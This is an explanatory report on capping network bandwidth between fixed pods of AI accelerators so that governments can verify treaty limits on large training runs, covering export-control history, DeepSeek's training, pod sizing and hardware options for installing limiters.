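# Limiting interconnect bandwidth to cap the size of AI training clusters

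## How AI chips are linked, and why training needs the links

An interconnect bandwidth limit caps how much data can pass between groups of AI chips each second. Under the limit, each group can still run a finished AI model, but the owner can no longer combine the groups efficiently to train a large new one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked out the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as a way for governments to check that a rival is keeping an agreement to restrict AI training.

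Companies train AI models on accelerators, chips built for AI computation. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). A single accelerator has too little memory and is too slow to train a large model. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of memory during training. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore fills about 35 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, according to APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and a working speed of about 400 trillion operations per second for each H100. Speed is the harder constraint, because a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train that model. Meta used up to 16,384 of them, and the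 most advanced models are usually trained on more than 100,000 accelerators, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### The layers of the interconnect

The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators. Engineers usually quote network speeds in bits per second and memory sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link of 400 gigabits per second (400 Gbps) carries 50 gigabytes per second (50 GB/s). NVIDIA's headline bandwidth figure for the links inside a rack is the total for both directions, whereas figures for network cards normally cover one direction.

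The fastest links join accelerators in the same server or rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, uses cables and dedicated switches to connect every accelerator in the group to every other at the same speed. The company's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. In July 2026 NVIDIA gave the rack's NVLink speed as 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each accelerator, or 1.8 TB/s each way. NVLink joined eight accelerators in the H100's generation and 72 in the next, and NVIDIA plans groups of up to 1,152. This growth matters for a bandwidth limit because a training run that fits inside one group never uses the links outside it.

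To reach another rack, data leaves through a network card and crosses one or more tiers of switches, over Ethernet or InfiniBand (a network standard common in supercomputers). The network cards in the Vera Rubin rack carry 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps) for each accelerator, according to NVIDIA's technical description of January 2026. That is 200 GB/s, a ninth of the NVLink speed. The ratio has been the same for some years. Data moves at 3,600 Gbps inside an H100 server and 400 Gbps out of it, according to APNIC.

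Capacity can fall again between larger groups of chips. In the cluster where Meta trained Llama 3, accelerators were connected at full speed within groups of 3,072, but the switches joining the groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic the groups could send. Meta arranged the work to keep traffic off those switches. The run on 16,384 accelerators needed at least six groups, so some traffic had to cross them, yet the chips still worked at 41% of their theoretical speed. Training can therefore run across moderately slow links, and a limit must cut bandwidth by far more than a factor of seven to obstruct it.

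A separate path leads to storage, the rest of the data centre and users. It carries training data and users' requests in, and answers out. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference, each tray of four accelerators in the Vera Rubin rack has one 800 Gbps link for this path, in addition to its four links to other racks. A limiter, the device or setting that enforces a bandwidth limit, has to cover this path too, because an operator could send training traffic through it.

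| Layer | Hardware in the Vera Rubin rack | Speed per accelerator, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Within the rack | NVLink 6 and its switches | 14.4 Tbps (1.8 TB/s) |
| Between racks | ConnectX-9 network cards, InfiniBand or Ethernet switches | 1.6 Tbps (200 GB/s) |
| To storage and users | BlueField-4 processor, one for four accelerators | 200 Gbps (25 GB/s) |

### One training step

Training repeats the same step many times. In its main configuration for Llama 3, Meta ran 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 accelerators, and split about 16 million tokens (words or fragments of words) among the copies at each step.

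The step begins with the forward pass, in which each copy of the model processes its share of the text layer by layer and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first, calculating how each parameter should change to reduce the errors in those predictions. These corrections, one per parameter, make up the gradient. Each copy has processed different text, so each has a different gradient. The accelerators average the gradients and send the result to every copy, an operation called an all-reduce. They can do this in a ring, where each accelerator adds its own values to those it receives and passes the sum on, or in a tree, which takes fewer stages. Every copy then applies the same correction, so the next step starts from identical models.

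Scher and Thiergart calculate that one of these steps took about 6.2 seconds. Meta recommended, based on its own analysis, training a model of this size on 16.55 trillion tokens, which comes to about a million steps at 16 million tokens each. One extra minute per step would therefore lengthen the run by about two years. The exchange adds little time over fast links, partly because accelerators can send gradients that are ready while other computation continues. But when the exchange takes longer than the computation, the accelerators sit idle until the data arrives.

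### How developers divide the work

Training many copies of a model on different data is called data parallelism. Each copy is too large for one accelerator, so developers also have to split the model across several. According to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), models with trillions of parameters need more than one form of parallelism at once, for both training and inference (running the finished model).

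Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across several accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of the product, and they have to exchange their parts before the next operation can use the result. These exchanges happen many times in a single pass, and developers usually keep them on the links inside a server. Meta used groups of eight accelerators, the number in one of its servers.

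In pipeline parallelism, successive layers of the model sit on different machines. Meta divided Llama 3 into 16 such stages. Each stage processes a small slice of the text, sends its intermediate results to the next stage and starts on the following slice. During the backward pass, the traffic runs the other way. Each stage exchanges data only with its neighbours, and the volume is much smaller than a full set of gradients, so this traffic can travel between racks. The small volume also makes a limit harder to design, because a bandwidth cap that blocks data parallelism may still allow a pipeline that spans many groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart analyse that case separately.

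A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back, and every accelerator may send data to every other. NVIDIA warns that slow links can eliminate the gains from expert parallelism in both training and inference. NVIDIA has an interest in saying so because it sells fast links, but Meta's engineers also planned around link speed for a model that has no experts. They put tensor parallelism on the fastest links, followed by context parallelism, which divides very long texts between accelerators, and then pipeline parallelism. They put data parallelism on the longest routes because it tolerates delay best.

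This ordering naturally divides a training cluster into groups of accelerators that each hold one copy of the model. With eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, one copy of Llama 3 occupied 128 accelerators, and in the main configuration the traffic between such groups came from data parallelism. A bandwidth limit restricts this traffic between groups.

### Why inference needs less

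Inference uses only forward passes, so there are no gradients to average across copies of the model. Each copy receives a request as tokens and returns an answer as tokens, and its answer does not depend on any other copy. A company could in principle put each copy in a different building.

The chips running one copy of a model still need fast links between them. The parameters of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up about 810 GB at 16 bits each. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so even one copy has to span two servers unless the operator compresses it. Larger groups of chips also serve requests more efficiently. A rule that slowed every link would damage inference along with training, so the proposal slows only the links between groups. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that, for one recent model, training needs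 roughly 100,000 times as much traffic in and out of a group as inference does.

Copies of a model are less independent in practice than in principle. As a model works through a long text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. NVIDIA's Rubin platform lets machines share these caches over the network, so that a later request on the same material doesn't have to start from the beginning. The company claims up to five times the throughput of conventional storage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not account for such caching in their experiments. An operator can serve a model without sharing caches between groups, but a strict bandwidth limit could still rule out one of the cheaper ways to serve it.

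### A ceiling between pods

Under the proposal, the operator divides the accelerators into pods, each large enough to run a model. Accelerators within a pod keep their fast links, but a limiter caps the rate at which data enters or leaves the pod. As an example, Scher and Thiergart use pods of 128 accelerators and a limit of 1 megabit per second (Mbps), about 1/500 of the speed of a 5G phone. That is fast enough for text requests and answers but too slow for the gradients exchanged in training. The aim is to deter large training runs by making them take something like 100 times as long, without making them strictly impossible.

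The most likely users are governments that have agreed to pause or restrict the training of large models and do not trust each other to comply. Scher and Thiergart have the United States and China in mind and assume that a cheater would have a state's resources. The party that runs the chips and must show compliance is called the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. The rule would target pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of that stage as a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. The measure appeals to the prover largely because the verifier can inspect cables, switches and traffic volumes without seeing the model, its code or its training data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also describe a domestic use, in which a company adopts the measure voluntarily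 and a regulator later makes it compulsory.

Chip designers could instead build the restriction into the accelerators. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, in which chips leave the factory in fixed sets, and O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links that could cap how many accelerators an owner can join together. A built-in restriction would be harder to remove, but it would take years to arrive, because new chips must be designed and brought into mass production, and it would not affect the chips already in data centres. NVIDIA alone counts millions of its chips in systems that use NVLink. If governments reached an agreement soon, those chips would make up most of what they had to control.

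A retrofit works on these existing accelerators because it changes only the network equipment around them. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high and expect it to take less than two years, whereas most of the other verification methods they survey still need years of research. The drawback is that inspectors have to enter the data centres, and cameras have to watch the equipment between visits. Operators can also undo the retrofit, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage if the rules need to change and as a weakness if a government decides to leave the agreement.

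Whether a retrofitted limit is worth negotiating over depends on how much it slows a large training run in practice and how easily a strongly motivated operator can defeat it, for example by running an undeclared cable between two pods or tampering with the limiter. The gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference is widest when copies of the model combine their gradients at every step. Newer methods such as DiLoCo narrow that gap by letting the copies train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

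## Choosing what the rule limits

An agreement that restricts the links between accelerators has to specify what it caps, which could be the speed of each chip's links, the number of chips an owner may join together, or the traffic that leaves a fixed group of chips. Each choice leaves operators a different way to assemble a large training cluster. The United States has already tried capping the link speed of individual chips, so there is some evidence of how a chip maker and an AI developer respond.

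### Capping the speed of each chip's links

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Commerce Department rule, covered a chip only if it reached thresholds for both computing power and data rate. A chip could reach the first with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The second was 600 GB/s, the total rate at which the chip could send data to and receive it from chips other than ordinary working memory. NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, only just reached both, with 312 trillion operations per second and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

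The bureau also counted any chip that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer couldn't comply by switching off some of the links in software. Officials took a chip's data rate from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. That is reasonable when the manufacturer wants to advertise fast chips. Under a treaty between rivals, the prover would have a reason to understate the traffic, so the verifier would have to measure it.

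NVIDIA responded by reducing its chips' interconnect bandwidth but not their computing power. Reuters reported in November 2022 that the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. NVIDIA told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 the company followed with the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for computing power, but NVIDIA could still sell it because a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both computing power and bandwidth.

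Within a year the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided that the test was not working. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explained that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau's announcement of the rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, confirms that interconnect bandwidth is no longer a criterion. (One reply to a commenter in the rule says that the bureau kept it, but the new thresholds don't include it.) From November 2023, a data-centre chip that reached the old computing threshold needed a licence, whatever the speed of its links. Chips with a third of that computing power also needed one if their computing power per square millimetre was high enough. The bureau added this density test to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining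 several smaller ones.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the bandwidth test had proven "too easy to game". NVIDIA's designs closely followed the thresholds. Its next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than the H800, but NVIDIA restored NVLink to 900 GB/s once the bandwidth test was gone. The H20 was the most powerful AI chip that Chinese firms could legally buy until a later policy opened the way to the H200, which is about six times as powerful, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

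The 2022 test had a more basic flaw than the loophole as a way to limit clusters, because it slowed the links inside a server but not the links between servers. An H800 could use the same 400 Gbps network card as an H100. The links inside an H100 server were nine times as fast as those between servers, and the links inside an H800 server were still four times as fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that a router or switch above the thresholds would not be subject to them, though separate controls on encryption might still apply. An owner who wanted a larger cluster could therefore buy more servers and switches.

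### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, according to the company's December 2024 technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

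DeepSeek's engineers did not use tensor parallelism, the technique that depends most on fast links inside a server. They could avoid it because they saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. They divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers.

That arrangement made the traffic between experts the main burden. Each token went to eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer. Those eight could have been in eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four. A token crossed the slower network once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the volume compared with the usual 16-bit format.

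Even with these savings, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which hides most of the delay by moving the data for one slice of text while the chips compute another. The method doesn't reduce the traffic. To use it, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, which made them unavailable for the model's arithmetic.

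By these figures, each H800 performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 400 trillion for Meta's H100s in the Llama 3 run. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and because the two models have very different designs. The slower links may have reduced DeepSeek's throughput by more than the gap of about 15%.

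A modest cut in link speed did not cap the size of DeepSeek's cluster. DeepSeek connected 256 servers at the usual network speed and completed a large run. But its success is poor evidence about a much stricter limit. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a pod of 128 chips shares 1 Mbps, while each of DeepSeek's chips had a network link 400,000 times as fast. None of the techniques DeepSeek used comes near to closing that gap.

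A rule has to distinguish links within a group of chips from links leading out of it. Setting a far lower limit on every chip's link speed would hurt inference as well as training, because the chips that share one copy of a model need fast links for both.

### Capping how many chips may be joined

A government could instead regulate cluster size directly. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on the number of chips an owner connects, or on the total bandwidth between them. The owner could regroup its chips as customers' needs changed, and a regulator could raise the cap for a project it had approved.

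It is hard to decide when chips count as connected, because almost every chip in a data centre can reach every other chip over some network, however slow. The 2022 export rule contained an early attempt at a definition, because it also restricted the supply of goods for supercomputers in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). An inspector can easily check physical size, but a cluster that was spread out enough could fall outside the definition.

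Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included a broader definition in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbps, or if they are working together on a task.

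Each part of that definition covers a weakness in the others. Location alone would miss a cluster divided between buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A bandwidth threshold covers sites with fast connections, but 25 Gbps is 25,000 times the 1 Mbps in their pod example, and methods such as DiLoCo need much less bandwidth than ordinary training. The third criterion would cover a run over slow links, but to apply it a verifier has to find out what the chips are doing, which a bandwidth limit is meant to make unnecessary.

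These criteria work well enough for deciding who has to register. Enforcing a maximum is harder, because something has to identify the chips on each network and refuse new connections once the group reaches the maximum size. Scher and Thiergart discuss a family of devices that could do this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Each accelerator has a secure processor that controls which other chips the accelerator can communicate with. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But every accelerator would need its own device, and both governments would have to trust it.

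A cap on the number of chips would also loosen as chips improved, because 16 later-generation accelerators can do several times the work of 16 H100s. The draft treaty avoids this by counting in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Owners could still hold many groups just below the cap, and those groups could train a model together if the bandwidth between them were high enough, so the rule would have to limit that bandwidth anyway.

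### Capping the traffic that leaves a pod

A pod-based rule fixes which chips belong to each group and limits their bandwidth to chips outside it. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a version called Fixed Set in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). They wanted to let companies export chips that the 2022 controls would otherwise have blocked. A foreign customer would receive a set of chips that could work together at full speed but could not combine with other sets to form a supercomputer.

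Fixed Set depends on the chips to enforce the boundary. The manufacturer has to build the restriction into the hardware, and it has to keep working even though the customer may own the chip for years and can take it apart. Building the restriction into the chip makes sense for an export control because the exporting country can regulate the manufacturer before the sale but may have no access to the customer's data centre afterwards.

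A treaty would bind both the United States and China. American companies design many of the accelerators, so China would have to trust a restriction inside American chips in American data centres. China's own chips would raise the same problem for the United States. Neither government could easily confirm that a chip contained no hidden way around the limit.

Scher and Thiergart, who credit Kulp and colleagues, kept the fixed groups but moved the limit into the network equipment outside the chips. They expect this to require only minor modifications to existing technology. They rate feasibility as high and estimate a lead time of under two years, but they assume that governments will admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres. Their estimates therefore reflect the technical difficulty, not the chance that governments will agree.

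With FlexHEG or Fixed Set, each accelerator carries its own guard. An external limit needs guards only at the pod's boundary, but the verifier has to watch for undeclared cables, because the limit fails if one crosses that boundary. The operator also loses flexibility, because inspectors have to supervise every move of a chip from one pod to another.

Pod limits help most when a verifier would otherwise have to account for every hour of chip time. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre declares what its chips have been doing and then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for an illegal training run. If the ceiling is 10^24 operations, and an H100 performs 400 trillion per second, an illegal run takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses that many in less than three days. Its owner would have to explain almost all of its chip time, and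 a small error in the accounts could conceal a violation. If the chips can't combine across pods, the unexplained hours in one pod are of little use to a run in another, and the accounts can be much less exact.

The limit does not restrict training inside a pod, so the size of the pod matters as much as the bandwidth figure.

### Choosing the size of a pod

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supplies a concrete aim. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations in total). DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that by a factor of about three, and the largest Llama 3 model by a factor of 38. Suppose that each pod is the largest group an owner could hold without registering it, which is 16 H100-equivalents. The time that such a pod needs to reach the ceiling is the total number of operations divided by the combined speed of its chips:

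10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

This calculation uses Meta's working speed of 400 trillion operations per second for each H100 and assumes that the chips run without interruption. It gives very different results for other pod sizes.

| Size of pod (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP inside one pod |
|---|---|
| 8 | 9.9 years |
| 16 | 5.0 years |
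| 40 | 2.0 years |
| 80 | 1.0 year |
| 128 | 7.4 months |
| 180 | 5.3 months |

Scher and Thiergart's example pod of 128 chips would be too large for this treaty. If it contained H100s, its owner could complete a prohibited run in seven and a half months, whatever the bandwidth limit. The same pod would be small enough for an agreement meant only to stop runs as large as Llama 3's, which would take it more than 23 years. A treaty with a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would need something stricter than small pods, since even 16 H100s could reach that total in 18 days.

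Negotiators can find the largest acceptable pod by working backwards from the total computation they want to prevent and the shortest time in which they could accept someone reaching it. An H100 working at Meta's speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and a single pod should need at least two years to reach it, a pod can contain about 40 H100-equivalents.

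The answer also depends on the chip speed negotiators assume. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers. If a developer used 8-bit numbers throughout and kept its chips as busy as Meta did, each H100 could perform about 800 trillion operations per second, and 16 of them would reach 10^24 operations in two and a half years. DeepSeek did not get near that rate, but its run shows that training with 8-bit numbers is practical. A cautious verifier would use the faster figure to choose the pod size.

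If a pod were too large, its limited memory would not prevent a large training run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Training would reach 10^24 FLOP after about two trillion tokens, a fraction of the number Meta and DeepSeek used. The main safeguard is how long a run takes inside one pod. Few companies would spend five years on one model while better training methods appeared. A government seeking a particular military capability might be more patient, and better methods would also let it get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

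Pods need to be large enough to hold the models they run for inference. The largest Llama 3 model, uncompressed, fits on 16 H100s but not on eight. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 670 GB at 8 bits, which is also slightly more than eight H100s can hold. A model with two trillion parameters would need 2,000 GB at 8 bits, too much for a pod of 16 H100s. An operator could instead use 16 H200s, which have the same computing power but hold about 2,250 GB, or 141 GB each. A rule that measures pods by computing power would permit that change, and the pod would take just as long to reach 10^24 FLOP.

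The thresholds don't work well for newer racks. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100, each have about two and a half times its computing power. A standard rack joins 72 of them, equal to about 180 H100-equivalents. Treated as one pod, the rack could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months. A pod of 16 H100-equivalents would contain only six Blackwell chips, and a limiter at the edge of the rack could not separate them, because their fastest links run through NVLink switches inside it. Governments that wanted pods this small would have to interfere with those switches as well, or accept a higher ceiling on training for newer hardware.

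Small pods also need more limiters. For 100,000 H100s, an agreement would require about 780 pods of 128 chips or 6,250 pods of 16, each with a boundary that inspectors have to check. Smaller pods slow training within a single pod, but whether an operator could split a run over hundreds of pods and stay within the traffic limit depends more on the bandwidth figure than on pod size.

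## Where a limit can be installed on existing hardware

Once governments have agreed which chips form a pod, someone has to restrict every link that crosses its boundary. The crudest method is to remove the cables. Operators can also keep the cables and set a limit on the switches or network cards, or send all of the pod's outside traffic through a separate device that limits it. Removing the cables is the easiest method to inspect, but the other methods let the parties choose how much bandwidth to allow.

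### Removing or replacing the cables

Copper cables carry fast signals for only three to five metres, so longer links between racks use optical fibre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of 256 H100s in 32 servers, with 256 fibres of 400 Gbps leading to similar installations. If technicians unplugged those fibres, the 256 chips would become a pod that could no longer use them to exchange gradients with its neighbours. This limit doesn't rely on firmware that someone could tamper with, and an inspector can check it by looking for empty ports.

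The chips still need a path for requests and answers. Some data centres have separate switches for storage and for user traffic, while others share them. In a shared network, technicians may have to rewire part of the pod before they can safely disconnect anything.

The remaining path can be slow. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips serving DeepSeek's models would generate about 385,000 tokens a second. A common format for streaming answers adds labels that bring each token to about 250 bytes, so the answers would take up about 0.77 Gbps. An ordinary 1 Gbps office network link could carry that, and nobody would have to set a rate because the port can't go faster. Ordinary ports do not go as low as the 1 Mbps in Scher and Thiergart's example, so a limit that strict needs equipment that counts the traffic and holds it back.

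A slow link also needs a slow port at each end. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists 25 Gbps as the lowest speed for the main ports on BlueField-4, the processor that handles storage and user traffic in the Vera Rubin rack. For a slower link, the operator would have to put a switch with slower ports between BlueField-4 and the link.

Unplugging cables requires little besides technicians' time, and work could begin as soon as the parties had a plan for each site. Technicians could plug the cables back in just as quickly, so inspectors would need seals or cameras on the empty ports.

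Inference may become less efficient if the boundary is in the wrong place. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek generated answers on groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips, and used groups of four servers to read the requests. A 144-chip group would not fit in a pod of 128 chips. DeepSeek could serve its models from fewer chips, but it would have to give up an arrangement it had chosen for efficiency.

### Setting a limit on the switches

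An operator can lower the speed of a switch's ports without replacing the cables. NVIDIA's Ethernet switches support port speeds from 1 to 400 Gbps, depending on the model. To set a limit below a port's lowest speed, the operator can use a rate limiter, a function that counts the bytes passing through the port. When traffic exceeds the limit, the switch either discards the excess or holds it in a queue. A training program would have to resend any discarded data, so its gradients would still arrive no faster than the limit permits.

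A limit on a switch's uplinks works only if the switch is at the pod's boundary. Two servers plugged into the same switch can exchange data without using its uplinks, so the limit doesn't affect traffic between them. If those servers belong to different pods, the operator has to limit each server's port or move one server to another switch.

Switch settings are easy to change. In NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026), an administrator configures the ports with one-line commands. Anyone with that access could remove a limit as easily as set one. The owner also normally chooses and updates the switch's operating system, so the verifier would have to approve the software and then stop the owner from replacing it.

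Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment. The prover controlled the software in their own version, and they acknowledge that the prover could easily falsify its reports. Within weeks, a company could use such a limit to support a voluntary promise, but a rival government would have little reason to rely on the limit.

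### Programmable network cards

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. BlueField-4, for example, has 64 processor cores. A DPU sits between a server and the network, and it can count, delay or block traffic regardless of what software the server runs.

NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode for data centres where the owner of the network does not trust whoever is using the servers. NVIDIA's guide explains how to set it up on the previous model, BlueField-3. The server can use the DPU as an ordinary network card but can't reach its settings, which administrators change over a separate management network. If the verifier controlled that network, the prover could run any program on the server without being able to lift a bandwidth limit set on the DPU. In NVIDIA's setup, administrators give all the DPUs the same master password, so anyone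 who obtained it could change every limit at the site.

The verifier would also have to trust the DPU's firmware, which comes from NVIDIA. BlueField-4 checks its software at startup and can produce cryptographic evidence of what it is running, but a Chinese inspector would still have to trust an American manufacturer, as they would with a restriction built into the chips.

In the Vera Rubin rack, traffic to other racks bypasses the DPU and goes through the ConnectX-9 cards. But NVIDIA's Astra system lets one DPU manage all the network cards in a tray. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, NVIDIA showed a DPU monitoring the traffic on every ConnectX-9 card in a working system, according to ServeTheHome. NVIDIA designed Astra for security and management, and the demonstration did not test a treaty limit. If Astra can also enforce a rate limit on those cards, installing a limit in these racks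 would mainly involve configuring a DPU that owners have already paid for.

Older servers would need more work. An operator could replace the network card that serves each H100 with a BlueField-3 DPU, which runs at the same speed of 400 Gbps, but a site with 100,000 H100s would need 100,000 DPUs. Technicians would have to take the servers out of service and open them. AMD sells a DPU that can work as a "bump in the wire", drawing power from the server but otherwise acting as a separate device on the network link. The owner still has to buy and install it, but the server needs no new drivers or other software.

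Amodo, an engineering company, has built a limiter from DPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that its 2026 prototype limited the bandwidth of individual trays, and they cite its success as evidence that interconnect limits are practical. They do not give the rate it enforced, the model of DPU or the result of any attempt to defeat it. The prototype supports the claim that existing DPUs can limit bandwidth, but it provides little evidence of how well they would resist a government trying to defeat the limit.

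### A separate device on the pod's uplink

If all of a pod's outside traffic passes through one link, a single device on that link can enforce the limit. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes a limiter at the boundary of each pod. In its main example, a pod is one rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators. The device measures traffic over a period such as a minute or an hour and keeps the average below the agreed rate. It only needs to count bytes, so the operator can encrypt all the traffic.

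A separate device gives each side more control over the firmware. Lucid Computing suggests that the two sides could each supply one and install them in series. Traffic then has to pass through both, so the stricter limit applies, and if one device is faulty or rigged, the other still enforces its own limit. Ordinary networking hardware can do this work, and the added delay should not bother users. According to Cankaya, models typically take 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, much longer than a network device needs to forward a packet.

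Cankaya estimates that the parts for a device that can read and fingerprint fast network traffic would cost less than $10,000. A limiter performs a simpler task, so $10,000 is a reasonable upper estimate for its parts. That would be less than 0.1% of the price of an installation of 256 H100s, which Cankaya values at $12 million. Installation, inspection and spare units would add to the limiter's cost.

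Spare units matter because a broken limiter can cut off the whole pod. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips producing 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million would earn about $100,000 a day. The operator would prefer a device that let traffic through when it failed, but breaking such a device would remove the limit. A second limiter on standby would keep the pod running without creating that loophole.

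The most disruptive part of Lucid Computing's design may be the change to the operator's software. Pods would accept only inference requests and return only answers. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod would do it and send back the result as a new request. Lucid Computing expects developers to adapt standard inference services without much trouble, but it expects more disruption for researchers who debug programs on the chips, install software as they go or read directly from data stores. The design would also send requests to pods at random, to obstruct training methods that need to reach a particular pod.

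Loading a model through a narrow uplink can take a long time. A model with six trillion parameters takes up 6 TB at 8 bits per parameter. It would take more than 13 hours to load at 1 Gbps, and about a year and a half at 1 Mbps. Either the pod needs its own copy on local storage or the parties need a supervised way to exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading approved models through a server that the verifier trusts.

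Lucid Computing calls its design rapidly deployable, but when it published the brief it had not built the design or tested it against attacks. It planned to prototype it on a partner's cluster over the following months. The company would benefit if governments adopted the approach, so its optimism about timing warrants some caution. The parts are available now, but a complete installation also needs physical protection and tested procedures, which are less developed.

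### Checking optical links with taps

A limiter has to receive data and control when it is sent on. Dimming the light in a fibre would leave the data rate unchanged until the signal became too weak to read, and then the link would fail.

Inspectors may also want a tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, so that they can check what gets past the limiter. Ulyssean built a prototype using physical taps in 2025 and Amodo built another in 2026, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who give no performance figures for either. Both prototypes were for a more ambitious form of verification, in which inspectors record the contents of the traffic and later repeat some of the computation to see whether it matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire leaving a cluster, designed so that the two sides need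 no processor that both trust.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of equipment that would sit behind a tap and compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each packet. The goal was to keep up with a 400 Gbps link. The hashing hardware in a BlueField-3 DPU reached only 162 Gbps, because every packet had to travel into and out of the card's memory. An ordinary server with 32 processor cores kept up when the packets were large, but not when they were very small. Amodo warns that this method could require a server about nine centimetres high for every link.

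Those results are less discouraging for a pod with a bandwidth limit, because the engineers had difficulty recording fast links, and a limit removes most of the traffic they would have to record. The BlueField-3 could hash more than a hundred times the traffic that a 1 Gbps limit allows. A limiter that only counts bytes doesn't need to hash anything.

The simplest tap is a glass splitter that diverts part of the light. Diverting half the light weakens the main link's signal by 3 decibels (dB), and one common type of 400 Gbps link may tolerate only 2.7 dB of loss over its whole length. Inspectors therefore have to divert much less light. The main link loses about 0.5 dB if the splitter diverts 10% and about 0.2 dB if it diverts 5%, plus small losses where technicians join the fibres.

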